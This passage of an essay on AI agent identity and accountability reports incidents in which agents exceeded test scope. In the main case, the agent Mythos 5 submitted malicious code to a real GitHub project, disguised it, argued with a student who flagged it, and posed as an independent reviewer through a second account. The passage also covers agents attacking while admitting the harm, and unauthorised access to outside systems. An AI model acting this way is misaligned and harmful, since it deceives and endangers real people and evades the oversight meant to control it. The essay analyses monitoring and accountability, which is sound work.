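AISI had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

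In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent altered the code to look harmless and argued with him. It then used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and liked it.

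Demir didn't realise that he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him begin to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the proposal. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

The agent seems to have treated the maintainer as part of the exercise, at least some of the time, so a verified identity for the *maintainer* might have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access.

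Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 added facts. Once about four facts had been added, it usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they acknowledged the harm when questioned.

The researchers then kept the 16 facts and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). The clear prohibition therefore prevented far more attacks than evidence about who the target was. The model received the facts as text in a summary, not as a signed credential, but a signature seems unlikely to have stopped a model that already gave the right answer when asked.

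### What an identity feature could have changed

An identity requirement in MCP or A2A would have made almost no difference to this incident. The agent opened accounts, sent emails and posted comments on the open web, where neither protocol controls who can take part. South describes how agents that operate websites directly, as a person would, bypass the authorization controls built for software. Even if GitHub had required agents to present a credential, this one could have signed up as a human.

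GitHub could close that gap by making every user prove they are a person, but millions of people who have done nothing wrong would then suffer the loss of privacy that critics fear.

AISI's own network would have been a better place to add an identity. Suppose all test traffic had to pass through a gateway that signed each request on AISI's behalf, using something like Web Bot Auth. The agent couldn't have removed the signature. GitHub could have seen that both accounts came from the same operator and told the maintainer that the friendly reviewer wasn't independent. That would have helped Demir when he was doubting himself. Someone could also have contacted AISI sooner. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July only because its security team spotted traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

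But a gateway like that works only if it also blocks traffic it hasn't signed, including Tor traffic. An operator with that much control could have stopped the agent from creating accounts or posting on GitHub. The gateway would have been most useful as a backup, in case the operator allowed something it shouldn't have.

Once AISI looked, it could work out whose agent this was without a credential. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on this and similar incidents at AI companies: "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." AISI has since said it is introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen and will require a reason before giving a test internet access. Either measure would do more to prevent a repeat than an identity feature.

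### Who has to keep which records

Supporters of agent identity often promise accountability more than prevention. But an identifier in a log is only a lead. Suppose Alice's company discovers in March that the 9:14 payment went to a fraudster. Its investigator needs records from several places:

| Who keeps the record | What it has to contain | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The finance server | The exact request, the time, the result and the credential | Nobody can show what the agent asked for |
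| The authorization server | Which user and agent received each token, with what permissions | The token's serial number leads nowhere |
| The platform running the agent | Which copy was running, its model and instructions, what it read and did | The trail stops at the platform |
| Each agent that hands on work | The original task, the next agent and the permissions it passed on | The sub-agent has no link to Alice |
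| Alice's employer | Who owned the agent, set it up and approved its access at the time | The trail ends at an account and not a person |

These records have to share an identifier for the task, and everyone has to keep them long enough. The agent's name alone isn't enough, because thousands of copies of the same agent may be running at once. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a chain of records running from the original data to the effect of an action, with one entry for every handoff between agents. If a single entry is missing, the investigator could be unable to prove that the records before and after it belong together.

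A complete chain still wouldn't settle who was responsible. It might lead to Alice, who only wanted the invoices paid, when the mistake was an administrator's decision to let the agent add new payees. In the AISI incident, some runs had the wrong task instructions, from which the agent inferred that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. Finding the people responsible means looking up who wrote those instructions and who approved internet access, and an agent credential wouldn't normally contain either.

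Good logs on one side of an attack may not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what the attackers did during a break-in. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

OpenAI and Hugging Face found the answer four days later by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's own investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents had stored the files. The agents were using other people's credentials, so an identity check at Hugging Face might well have pointed to innocent users first.

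Records also help only if someone searches them. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

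This is the best argument for accountability through identity. If the organisation that Claude had broken into had wanted to complain in January, a verified identity on the traffic would have shown it whom to contact, and one complaint might have led Anthropic to the right transcript months earlier. This only works if the identity leads to an operator with a monitored inbox and a duty to investigate, which a protocol specification can't supply.

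### A trial that could show a safety benefit

A useful trial would separate the effect of identity from that of narrow permissions, since most proposals introduce both together. Researchers could set up copies of a realistic workplace, with agents that handle invoices, email and customer records, and assign each copy at random to one of four arrangements:

| | Agents share a credential | Each agent has a verified identity |
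|---|---|---|
| **Broad permissions** | Roughly today's pasted key | Identity alone |
| **Narrow permissions** | Permissions alone | Both |

All four would keep equally detailed logs. A separate team would then attack each copy in all seven ways listed at the start, without knowing which arrangement it had. The main result would be the share of attacks that end in a harmful action, such as a payment to the wrong account. The researchers should also count how many legitimate tasks each arrangement blocks, because a server that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

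The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose 20% of attacks succeed with narrow permissions alone, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 15% when they add identities. They would need about 900 attacks in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more if many of the attacks hit the same server, since those results wouldn't be independent.

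The accountability claim needs its own test, which would be cheaper. Researchers could give investigators logs from successful attacks, with agents' identities removed from a random half of the logs, and ask who was responsible. They would measure how long each investigator took and how often each was right. They should also count how often investigators blamed the wrong person, and include attacks that used stolen credentials, because a verified name could make investigators too confident.

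If the results were good, a company that hosts thousands of MCP servers could repeat the comparison in ordinary use, as Google did with certificates. It could turn on identity checks for a random 1% of servers whose owners agree and compare them with another 1% without the checks. Serious incidents would probably be too rare to count at first, so the company could track blocked uses of stolen tokens, unauthorised changes that someone had to reverse, and how long it took to cut off the right agent after a complaint. It should publish in advance what it will measure and how small a difference it would count as no benefit.
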